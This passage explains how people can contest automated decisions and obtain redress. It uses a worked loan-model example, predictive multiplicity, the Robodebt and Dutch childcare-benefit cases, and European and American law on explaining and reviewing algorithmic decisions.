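The applicant who has repaid €8,000 has a much stronger case. With the correct debt, x2 = 1.2, the network gives:

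h1 = 3 − 1.2 = 1.8

h2 = 1.2 − 1 = 0.2

z = 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1

The probability of repayment is about 0.75, so the lender's network would have approved the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is epistemically contestable if the true features lead to a different result and the model is correct. The lender can hardly dispute that the model is correct, because it relies on that model.

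To make this case, the applicant needs a copy of the record, proof of the repayment, and a way to find out whether the correction changes the result. Not every correction does; if the applicant had repaid only €2,000, the score would be −0.1 and the refusal would stand. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend *what-if access*, which lets people run the model on a limited number of inputs they choose.

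Counterfactual explanations do not reliably reveal wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her ratio of debt to income. If the explanation mentions the ratio she would have needed, she can calculate that hers is already lower and notice the error, but an explanation about something else will not alert her. In the running example, a letter saying that €17,500 of debt would have been low enough would reveal the error, but one recommending €5,000 more income would not.

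It is simpler to show people their records and ask whether the records are accurate. This would also catch errors in information that applicants never supplied, such as a court judgment against someone with the same name. The lender can then correct the record and rerun the application without explaining h1 or h2.

### When equally good models disagree

Even if every figure in the record is right, the applicant can question the model. Developers make many choices that have no single right answer, such as which random values to start training from or which past borrowers to include in the data. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this disagreement *predictive multiplicity* and a collection of such models a *Rashomon set*. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier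 work that calls the result a "crisis of justifiability", because an applicant can fairly ask why the lender used the model that refused them.

Suppose the lender retrains its network 100 times with different choices of this kind, and 40 of the resulting models approve the applicant while 60 refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the features are accurate,

P(a model from this process is wrong about this person) ≥ min(0.4, 0.6) = 0.4

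If approval is the epistemically correct decision, the 60 models that refuse are wrong, and if refusal is correct, the 40 that approve are wrong, so at least 40 per cent are wrong in either case. Because the 100 models are a sample, 0.4 is an estimate of the lower bound for the training process as a whole.

This is the chance that a model drawn from the lender's training process errs on this person, which is different from the chance that this refusal is wrong. The lender has already chosen a model that refused, so the decision is wrong only if approval is correct. Counting the models does not show how likely that is.

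The bound also doesn't show whether most models approved or refused. If 90 of the 100 models approved and the lender happened to use one of the other 10, the applicant would have a better complaint, yet the bound would fall to 0.1. Applicants should therefore ask how many models approved and how many refused.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the smaller of the two shares the *conflict ratio* and test a practical way to measure it. The developer finds the most accurate model, trains many others with different settings and resampled data, and keeps those that are close enough to it in accuracy. Varying the data is essential. In a simulation where half the people were impossible to classify, 10,000 models trained on the same data missed much of the conflict, while 200 models trained on resampled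 data found most of it.

A few hundred models may be enough to find most of the people whose predictions depend on the choice of model. Frohnapfel and colleagues used simple decision trees on data from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, and found that a set of 500 models gave conflicting predictions for about 48 per cent of people. A method that finds every sufficiently good tree produced more than 2 million, but the share rose only to 52 per cent.

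The result depends on which models count as equally good. In a test on employment data, the best model was 77.6 per cent accurate, and Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate. A lender could reasonably object to being compared with models so much worse than its own. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring the models to come from the same selection process and meet its standard for accuracy. Frohnapfel and colleagues also warn that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the developer tried too few different models, and that another type of model could give a different ratio.

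Disagreement may also mean the case is hard, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out. If all 100 models put the probability of repayment between 0.45 and 0.55, they agree that the applicant is a borderline risk. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.9, the lender knows very little about this person.

Freiesleben and colleagues list predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. By itself, it is a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it, because an approved applicant could have the same 40 to 60 split, and few people would want the lender to cancel that loan. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers involve a human in cases with a high conflict ratio. Developers can also combine several models into a system that gives no answer when the models disagree too much. *On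 Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that this reduced arbitrary predictions in medicine and improved accuracy. A lender could pass such cases to an employee, who could ask the applicant for more information.

### Facts the model never saw

That information might change the decision even if the record and the model are both right. Freiesleben and colleagues call a new fact e *overruling evidence* if it moves the true probability across the threshold. For a refused applicant, this means

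p(x) ≤ τ, but p(x, e) > τ

In their example, a student accused of cheating produces earlier drafts and handwritten notes. The loan applicant might have paid rent on time for ten years, but the lender's network has no input for rent history.

Philosophers have long held that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that the best possible predictor makes no more mistakes, on average, when given more features. Their proof works for a threshold of 0.5. A bank with a higher threshold deliberately refuses some people who would probably repay, and more information could lead it to refuse more of them. If the bank's threshold reflects what each kind of mistake costs, more information will not increase the expected cost of its mistakes, but it may increase their number.

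The lender has no model that includes rent, so the applicant has to argue that ten years of rent payments makes enough difference, and the lender has to judge that argument without a score. The lender should also expect applicants to mention only the facts that help them. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the person.

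Explanations can help here by showing what the new evidence has to rebut. In an example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the model would not rate him as high risk if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. Huang and Grote call this a *failure to generalise*. Yaojun can learn from the counterfactual which pattern to dispute, but he needs to know a good deal about diet, iron and his illness to dispute it.

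### When the prediction is right but the reason is unlawful

A decision can also be wrong when the prediction is accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination out of their framework, noting that a model trained on data from a biased society can be epistemically correct and still discriminate.

A single counterfactual may be enough to overturn a decision as discriminatory. If an employer rejected a candidate but would have interviewed them had they been white and otherwise identical, the decision depended on race. The candidate does not have to show that the model misjudged their ability, because the dependence on race is itself wrong. The finding that explanations reveal only nearby errors therefore applies to mistaken predictions, not to this kind of discrimination.

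Huang and Grote imagine an employer who rejects Kenji but would have hired him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure, and a recourse method would recommend it, but Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race to contest the decision.

The counterfactual is often only part of the case against a decision. Kyle Behm would have needed to know that a better score on the personality test would have got him an interview. He would also have needed to show that bipolar disorder caused the low score and had little bearing on the job. Behm had reports from previous jobs that supported the last point, but another candidate with the same score might have none.

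The number of counterfactuals to check can grow quickly. A model might reject a non-white woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. With ten features, each with two possible values, there are 1,023 other combinations to test. An employer that picks which results to disclose can easily omit the damaging one.

### Letting people query the model

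Huang and Grote therefore propose letting decision subjects choose the counterfactuals themselves and query the model a limited number of times. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a higher test score, then with a different race. This makes it harder for the employer to select convenient explanations, and it lets candidates use facts that only they know.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes a similar proposal after studying 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. The people challenging a decision succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases where they had at least some access to evidence about the system, such as its outputs, and in only 1 of 11 where they had none. Stewart warns that this does not show that access causes success, since people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. One person did all the coding, and borderline cases counted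 as having access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which could make access look more decisive than it was. The figures are better evidence that challenges without access are rare and weak than that queries would help them succeed.

The lender might object that queries would let competitors copy its network. Near the applicant's record, the score is x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5, so someone who received exact probabilities could convert them back into scores and work out the formula's three numbers from three well-chosen queries. Copying a large network would take far more queries, but researchers have shown that attackers can reconstruct models from their outputs and infer sensitive information from counterfactuals.

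Limiting queries and answering only "approve" or "refuse" both reduce this risk, but they also make it harder for an honest applicant to find an error. Stewart suggests giving access through licensed representatives in high-risk areas. Trade secrecy should not prevent a challenge either. In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019) describe a Houston school district that used a secret statistical method to evaluate teachers and dismissed some of them. The teachers won in court by arguing that they lacked the information to "meaningfully challenge" the dismissals.

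Applicants could also use queries to learn how to game the system. Huang and Grote worry that people who are already privileged would be best at this, which could deepen inequality. Contesting a decision leaves little room for gaming, because the applicant has to prove what was true when the lender made it. The queries could still help someone manipulate their next application, but so could a letter saying that €17,500 of debt would have been low enough.

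Selbst and Barocas warn that experimenting with a model may reassure people more than it informs them. An applicant who tried only debts of up to €10,000 might assume that further debt counts the same, and never discover the double penalty. This is a good reason not to rely on a few queries to understand a whole model. The warning applies less to an applicant who enters €12,000 instead of €20,000 to check whether the refusal stands, because the applicant does not have to infer a rule.

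The person who has to find the error bears the heaviest burden. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows the facts of their own life but not which ones are relevant. A case worker of the kind Vredenburgh recommends could suggest what to ask. Deployers could also publish which features usually matter most, so that people do not waste their queries.

The lender can take on much of the burden by showing applicants their records before it decides and by telling them, without being asked, how many equally good models disagreed. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already entitle people to such evidence, and they doubt that an organisation unable to provide it should automate the decision.

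An individual cannot detect some errors, however many queries they get. An American employment regulator showed that iTutorGroup's hiring software had systematically rejected applicants over 55. A rejected applicant of 56 could have asked what would have happened at 54, but only if they had suspected that age was the reason. Stewart notes that the regulator could show the pattern only because it could compare results across many applicants. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that public-interest groups play a similar role when harm is spread across a population or hard to trace to one person.

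## Redress: reversing decisions and repairing harm

Suppose the applicant's challenge succeeds, and the lender accepts that the debt was €12,000 and that it should have approved the loan. Redress is what the lender now does about its mistake. A full remedy has five parts:

- *Reversal.* The lender approves the loan on the terms it was offering when it refused.
- *Correction of records.* The lender changes the debt to €12,000 in its own file and wherever it sent the old figure, such as a credit bureau that supplies other lenders.
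- *Compensation.* If the applicant borrowed €10,000 elsewhere at 14 per cent when this lender would have charged 8 per cent, the refusal has cost them €600 a year.
- *Repair for others.* If the lender missed the repayment because a payment file failed to load, it probably missed other customers' repayments too. It finds those customers, reruns their applications and contacts anyone whose result changes.
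- *Change to the system.* The lender fixes the loading process so that the error does not happen again next month.

International human rights law has a similar list, which also includes rehabilitation, such as psychological care, and "satisfaction", such as a public apology.

People often get some parts of redress without the others. In August 2020, British exam authorities replaced algorithm-generated grades with teachers' assessments. This reversed the decisions but did not make up for the distress or for the opportunities some students lost through the delay.

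### Explanation without redress, and redress without explanation

Even a complete and accurate explanation will not get the applicant a loan if the lender has no procedure for reopening a refusal.

Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a certain kind of harm has to pay for it, whether or not they were careless. Under such a rule, for example, a lender might owe €500 to every applicant who proved that it had refused them because of a false record. In October 2024 the European Union extended its strict liability for defective products to software. But those rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, so they would not help someone whose only loss is a more expensive loan.

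Automatic repayment requires even less of the applicant. The lender discovers the loading error, reruns the affected applications and pays people what the error cost them. Some of them first learn of the error when the money arrives. But a person who receives an unexplained €600 cannot tell whether the amount is right or whether the credit bureau still has the false debt on record. The lender needs to tell them briefly what went wrong, how it calculated the payment and whom to contact with questions.

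### How Robodebt turned yearly income into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme led to one of the largest cases of redress for automated decisions. People on welfare benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for that fortnight depends on what they earned. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government automatically compared these reports with tax records of their annual income.

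The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes how the system worked. It divided a person's yearly pay by 26 and treated the result as their pay in each fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the government asked them for evidence that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they failed to provide it.

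Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (all amounts in this case are in Australian dollars). Someone works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each, loses the job, and claims the benefit for the other 13. They correctly report that they earned nothing in those fortnights. Their income for the year is $26,000, so the system calculates:

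assumed pay = 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

assumed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450 a fortnight

debt = 13 × 450 = $5,850

This person owes nothing. But somebody who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, and reported no earnings while claiming, would owe $5,850. Both people have the same yearly income and made the same reports, so any calculation based only on those figures gives the same result for both.

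According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the government's letters and messages referred to a difference between the tax office's information and the information used to calculate the recipient's benefits. They asked the recipient to check, confirm or update their employment income. The checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were at least five years old.

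The government wrote to Deanna Amato at her old address, so she did not know she was supposed to reply. When she did not answer, it claimed a debt of $2,754, added a penalty and seized her tax refund (Victoria Legal Aid, *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case*, 2019).

### How the fault came to light

Some people challenged their debts and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Beach (2026) records in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government kept using the method. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so everyone else's remained in place.

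By the end of 2016, critics were publicly saying that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The government paused the system in January 2017 to improve it. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, concluded that the system was consistent with the law, and the government restarted it.

The Ombudsman had relied on misleading information to reach this conclusion. Internal legal advice from 2014 had warned that averaging might not comply with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another intentionally misled staff preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not have considered key admissions.

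In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. That November, about a week before the hearing in Amato's case, the government conceded that the averaged debt, the 10 per cent penalty and the seizure of the tax refund had all been unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court*.

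### What the government paid back

The government had claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It promised to cancel the debts and refund the money, and it searched its own records to find the debts. The government had refunded $707.9 million by the time the Federal Court of Australia considered the first settlement in June 2021, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

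That settlement ended a class action, in which a few people sued on behalf of about 648,000 others. The government agreed to pay a further $112 million, mostly to compensate people for the years they had been without their money. After $8.4 million in legal costs, this came to about $260 each for the 394,000 people who qualified. About 202,000 others received nothing because the government had calculated their debts from payslips and other evidence they supplied. The settlement also prevented them from bringing similar claims.

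The judge thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he found little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He said a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

More evidence emerged after a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to obtain documents and question witnesses. It found that averaging broke the Social Security Act, often produced inaccurate results and caused suffering to recipients and their families. It also found that the proposal Cabinet approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the advice that using it to determine benefits was unlawful.

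With this evidence, lawyers for the class appealed against their own settlement in 2024. They added a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that depends on whether officials knew their actions were unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to that. The government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement, without admitting liability, and Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. The averaging formula had been public knowledge for years by then, but the second settlement became possible only with evidence about the officials' conduct.

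About 125,000 people registered for a share of the $475 million Robodebt settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The company that financed the appeal was due to receive $35 million of it, about half what it had planned to ask for. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company has appealed, and any increase would leave less for the people registered.

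Each claimant chooses between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. In the Federal Court of Australia's notice, the proposed fixed payment was between $750 and $1,750 for most people from whom the government had collected money. People who had paid nothing could receive between $350 and $1,000 if they proved that the false debt had caused them some other loss. An individual assessment can bring up to $20,000 for distress and inconvenience resulting from a financial loss, and up to $50,000 for an injury or psychiatric illness that a medical practitioner confirms. People who became mentally ill after someone close to them died can also receive compensation if a false debt contributed to the death.

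As of October 2026, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and payments for individual assessments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The people with the most serious injuries will therefore wait longest, until more than eight years after the scheme ended. The government will not tax the compensation or count it as income when calculating benefits. Counting it as income could have reduced people's benefits and so taken back part of the compensation. Recipients still have to report changes in their savings.

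### What kind of explanation would have exposed it sooner

Robodebt did not use a neural network, so the government could have explained the method in one sentence: "We do not know when you earned your $26,000, so we assumed you earned $1,000 every fortnight." Most people with irregular work would have spotted the mistake immediately.

A counterfactual explanation could have made matters worse. In the example, the system would not have claimed a debt if the person had reported earning $1,000 a fortnight. That explanation is true of the formula, but a person who had reported their income honestly and followed it as advice would then report money they had never earned and lose $450 of benefit each fortnight.

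The plain sentence would have helped people challenge their debts, but it might not have stopped the scheme. The government continued for almost three years after critics publicly described the method, despite tribunal rulings against it for much of that time. Ministers and the Ombudsman needed a justification of the whole system, including its legal basis and evidence that averages matched people's actual earnings. An honest attempt to write one would have brought up the 2014 legal advice before the government sent any letters. Comparing a few hundred averages with real payslips would have revealed the inaccuracy just as early.

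The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, several of which would give different people different explanations. It recommended that government websites explain automated decisions in plain language and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that senior officials be told about tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings so that one person's success can help others. Another recommendation was that the government not collect a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it, which would have helped people who could not afford to pay before their dispute was settled.

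### A Dutch case with a learned model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be incorrect, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority later found that one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could not have explained the score to the parents. Officials often treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded the entire benefit back.

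By early estimates, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee condemned their treatment, and the government promised €30,000 to each affected family. The cabinet resigned the following month. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, none of which went to the parents.

Parents could receive the €30,000 without proving that the model had selected them or that their nationality had raised their score, which few could have done. Much of the harm also came from the harsh recovery rules, which people had written and applied. A flat payment was therefore a reasonable way to compensate families without first explaining thousands of scores, although some had lost far more than €30,000. Changing the system, however, required someone to examine the model's inputs, because until then nobody outside the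 authority could know that nationality was among them and had to be removed.

### Who has to start the process

Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that the law should give people a right to contest AI decisions quickly and to obtain redress. They point out that someone who bought a faulty radio could complain to the seller and get a replacement or refund, whereas people who deal with AI systems often have nowhere to complain. They consider existing European data protection law too weak, partly because its safeguards for automated decisions exclude many systems that are not fully automated.

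A right to redress would have helped the refused applicant in the opening example, whose lender had no procedure for reopening decisions. But the comparison with a radio makes redress look easier than it is. The owner of a broken radio can hear that it is broken, has a receipt and knows which shop to go back to. A refused applicant may not know that the lender used a network to help make the decision or that it relied on a false figure, and is not the customer of the company that built the network. Fanni and colleagues use medical chatbots as their main example, where the person at risk is at least talking to the system and can see its advice.

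Even when people have a right to redress, someone has to notice the harm, find the right body to complain to, collect evidence and appeal if the first answer is unsatisfactory. Lawmakers can move some of this work to the deployer. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. These rules would have made claims easier to prove, but only for people who already suspected they had one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

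An ombudsman is cheaper and quicker than a court, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed one for AI in 2023. This would suit someone with a single wrong refusal, which is rarely worth a lawsuit. Relying on an ombudsman for larger faults is risky, as Robodebt showed, because an ombudsman who depends on an organisation's own account can end up clearing an unlawful system. The Royal Commission therefore recommended giving the Commonwealth Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and placing a legal duty on officials to help with investigations.

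### One claim or many

Collective claims suit errors that affect many people in the same way. Few Robodebt victims could have afforded to sue over a debt of a few thousand dollars, and in 2021 the Federal Court of Australia described many of them as vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge the government. Their law firm agreed to charge only if it won, and to cover any government legal costs the applicants had to pay. The judge doubted that the case would have happened otherwise. A 2020 EU directive lets approved organisations bring similar actions for consumers, including over breaches of the AI Act. But it covers claims against businesses, so it would probably not help people with claims against a welfare agency.

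But group members do not all have the same interests. In 2021, court-appointed lawyers representing group members' interests argued that about 254,000 people who would get no money should be allowed to leave the case and keep their right to sue. The judge allowed this only for the 680 people who had filed objections. An individual claim avoids this problem and can take account of how the error affected a particular person, but the victim has to do more. A Robodebt victim with a psychiatric illness has to find medical evidence about the effects of a debt that may be ten years old.

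Fixed payments for everyone, with individual claims for people who lost more, would combine the advantages of both. The 2026 settlement comes close, but people had to register even for a fixed payment. The 125,000 who registered are fewer than a third of the 433,000 people from whom the government had claimed false debts. Some of the others may have chosen not to take part, but some had probably moved house, missed the message or wanted nothing more to do with the agency. The government had already used its own records to refund hundreds of thousands of people, and it could have used the same records to pay them a basic sum automatically.

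Registration does not help people who do not know that anything happened to them. Robodebt victims eventually noticed a demand or a missing tax refund, but a rejected job candidate may notice nothing. An American regulator's case against iTutorGroup over its rejection of older applicants involved more than 200 people in this position. A regulator can order an organisation to notify people, so that they do not have to discover the problem or file a complaint first. Finland's data protection ombudsman did this in 2021, after police had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software without proper privacy safeguards to try to identify possible victims of child abuse. The ombudsman ordered the police to inform the people whose data they had used and to ask the company to erase the data.

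Deployers could have a similar duty whenever they find a fault, as a car manufacturer has to recall cars with bad brakes. The lender that discovers its loading error would have to search its old applications and write to everyone whose refusal depended on a false debt. This would put the work on the organisation that has the records and caused the harm. But it would also give the lender a reason not to look for faults, so a regulator or auditor would need the power to order a search.

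## What the law says an explanation must enable

Few lenders volunteer evidence against their own decisions, so refused applicants depend on what the law requires lenders to disclose. In the European Union, the main duty to disclose comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation processes about them and, if it has made an automated decision, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision. In February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the EU's highest court settled the question.

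### A phone contract in Vienna

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told CK her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything else, and lost in October 2019.

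CK now had a final judgment in her favour but still no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert said it should disclose at least CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

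The Vienna court had reason to want a check because the score the company disclosed to CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the company's actual assessment had led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month.

### What makes information meaningful

The Court of Justice noted that some language versions of the GDPR use words closer to "useful" or "relevant" where the English has "meaningful", and it treated these meanings as complementary. It then reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their Article 22 rights to express their view of it and contest it. The Court therefore held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The Court thus values an explanation for what it enables people to do, which is also the basis of the argument against technical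 explanations.

The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and the person must be able to tell which of their data it used. This duty applies however complex the system is. A complex formula alone does not meet it, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The lender in the loan example could not comply by sending the applicant h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and z = −0.5, even if it also sent the network's nine adjustable numbers.

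The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could accept as sufficient a statement of the extent to which a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the Court offered it only as one possibility, and did not say which of the many true counterfactuals a company should choose. "A debt of €17,500 would have been low enough" and "an income of €35,000 would have been high enough" both seem to qualify.

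An applicant who suspects a mistake in the file should also ask for a copy of the data. The Court based the right to check one's data on the opening words of Article 15, separately from the right to an explanation. A lender answering both requests in one letter could write: "We used your income of €30,000 and your debts of €20,000. With debts of €17,500 or less, we would have approved the loan." This letter would probably satisfy many judges, although it leaves out the double penalty on debt above €10,000. An applicant could argue that the penalty is one of the "principles actually applied", and the judgment does not settle how much detail that phrase requires.

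In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the content, timing and presentation of explanations (summarised in Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, 2026). The draft would require organisations to provide two forms of explanation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026).

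### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country cannot decide in advance how to balance access against secrecy in every case. A company that claims secrecy has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. For the refused loan, a judge could inspect the network's weights, confirm the €17,500 and release only that figure.

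This arrangement protects the lender's network from competitors and lets someone other than the lender check the explanation. But it helps only people already in a dispute. CK waited more than five years after her first victory for this ruling, which did not decide whether the operator should have given her the contract.

### When a score counts as a decision

CK's operator refused the contract, but another company calculated the score. This arrangement could leave an applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the scoring company can say that it made no decision and the company that refused the contract can say that it does not know how the score was calculated.

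The Court of Justice had addressed this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. The agency therefore owes the applicant an explanation, which makes sense because it has the information.

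"Draws strongly" is a vague test. A bank that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly meets it. If its employees consider the score alongside payslips and rent history, and often disagree with it, the score and the refusal might not count as automated decisions. A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the network recommends. According to the trade publication PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), that would not be enough under the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance, which said that the human assessor needs real authority to overrule the system and has to use it when warranted.

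### The Uber fine

Article 22 forbids fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could earn nothing through Uber. The regulator also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these automated decisions. The events took place between 2018 and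 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. In Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers a single year and omits the fraud suspensions, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers the system affected. The dispute over permanent deactivations is more serious for the regulator because it concerns what happened.

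Explaining the deactivations better would not have been enough, because the regulator's main objection was that no human had looked at the cases first. The fine also does not compensate anyone. The case began in 2020, when the French regulator received a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Six years later, a digital rights group that had helped the drivers was still preparing a class action for compensation.

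In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company may make a decision by automated means alone even if a human could have made it. In PPC Land's view, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

### Three European rights compared

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply if an employee genuinely makes the decision, even with a network's help. Two newer EU laws cover some of these cases.

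| Law | When the right applies | What the person can learn | What the person can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | The data used, and the procedure and principles actually applied | Ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision | Express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision |
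| AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a decision with similarly serious effects on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | The article itself gives no right to a review |

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, suits the refused applicant best. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If an employee looks at the network's output of 0.38 and then refuses the loan, the applicant may lose the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR but is still protected by Article 18 of the directive. The lender must also tell a refused applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. The review is the weak point, because Article 18 does not specify what evidence should change the lender's mind, and an employee who reads the same file with the same false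 debt will probably reach the same conclusion.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many more kinds of decision, including hiring, education and public benefits. The person must also consider that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters less to borrowers than to someone like a job candidate rejected by a recruiter who had seen an AI system's ranking. The candidate could learn what part the ranking played in the decision and what other factors counted. To get the rejection reversed, they would have to rely on another law, such as one against discrimination.

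It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for systems like these, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the delay does not affect it. But the right depends on a system being "high-risk", and the rules for classifying systems are in Chapter III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) also describes the new date as applying to the listed systems themselves. A deployer could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission clarifies this, a candidate would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

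### Specific reasons in American law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender has to state its specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty is the same whether a neural network, a scorecard or a loan officer made the decision.

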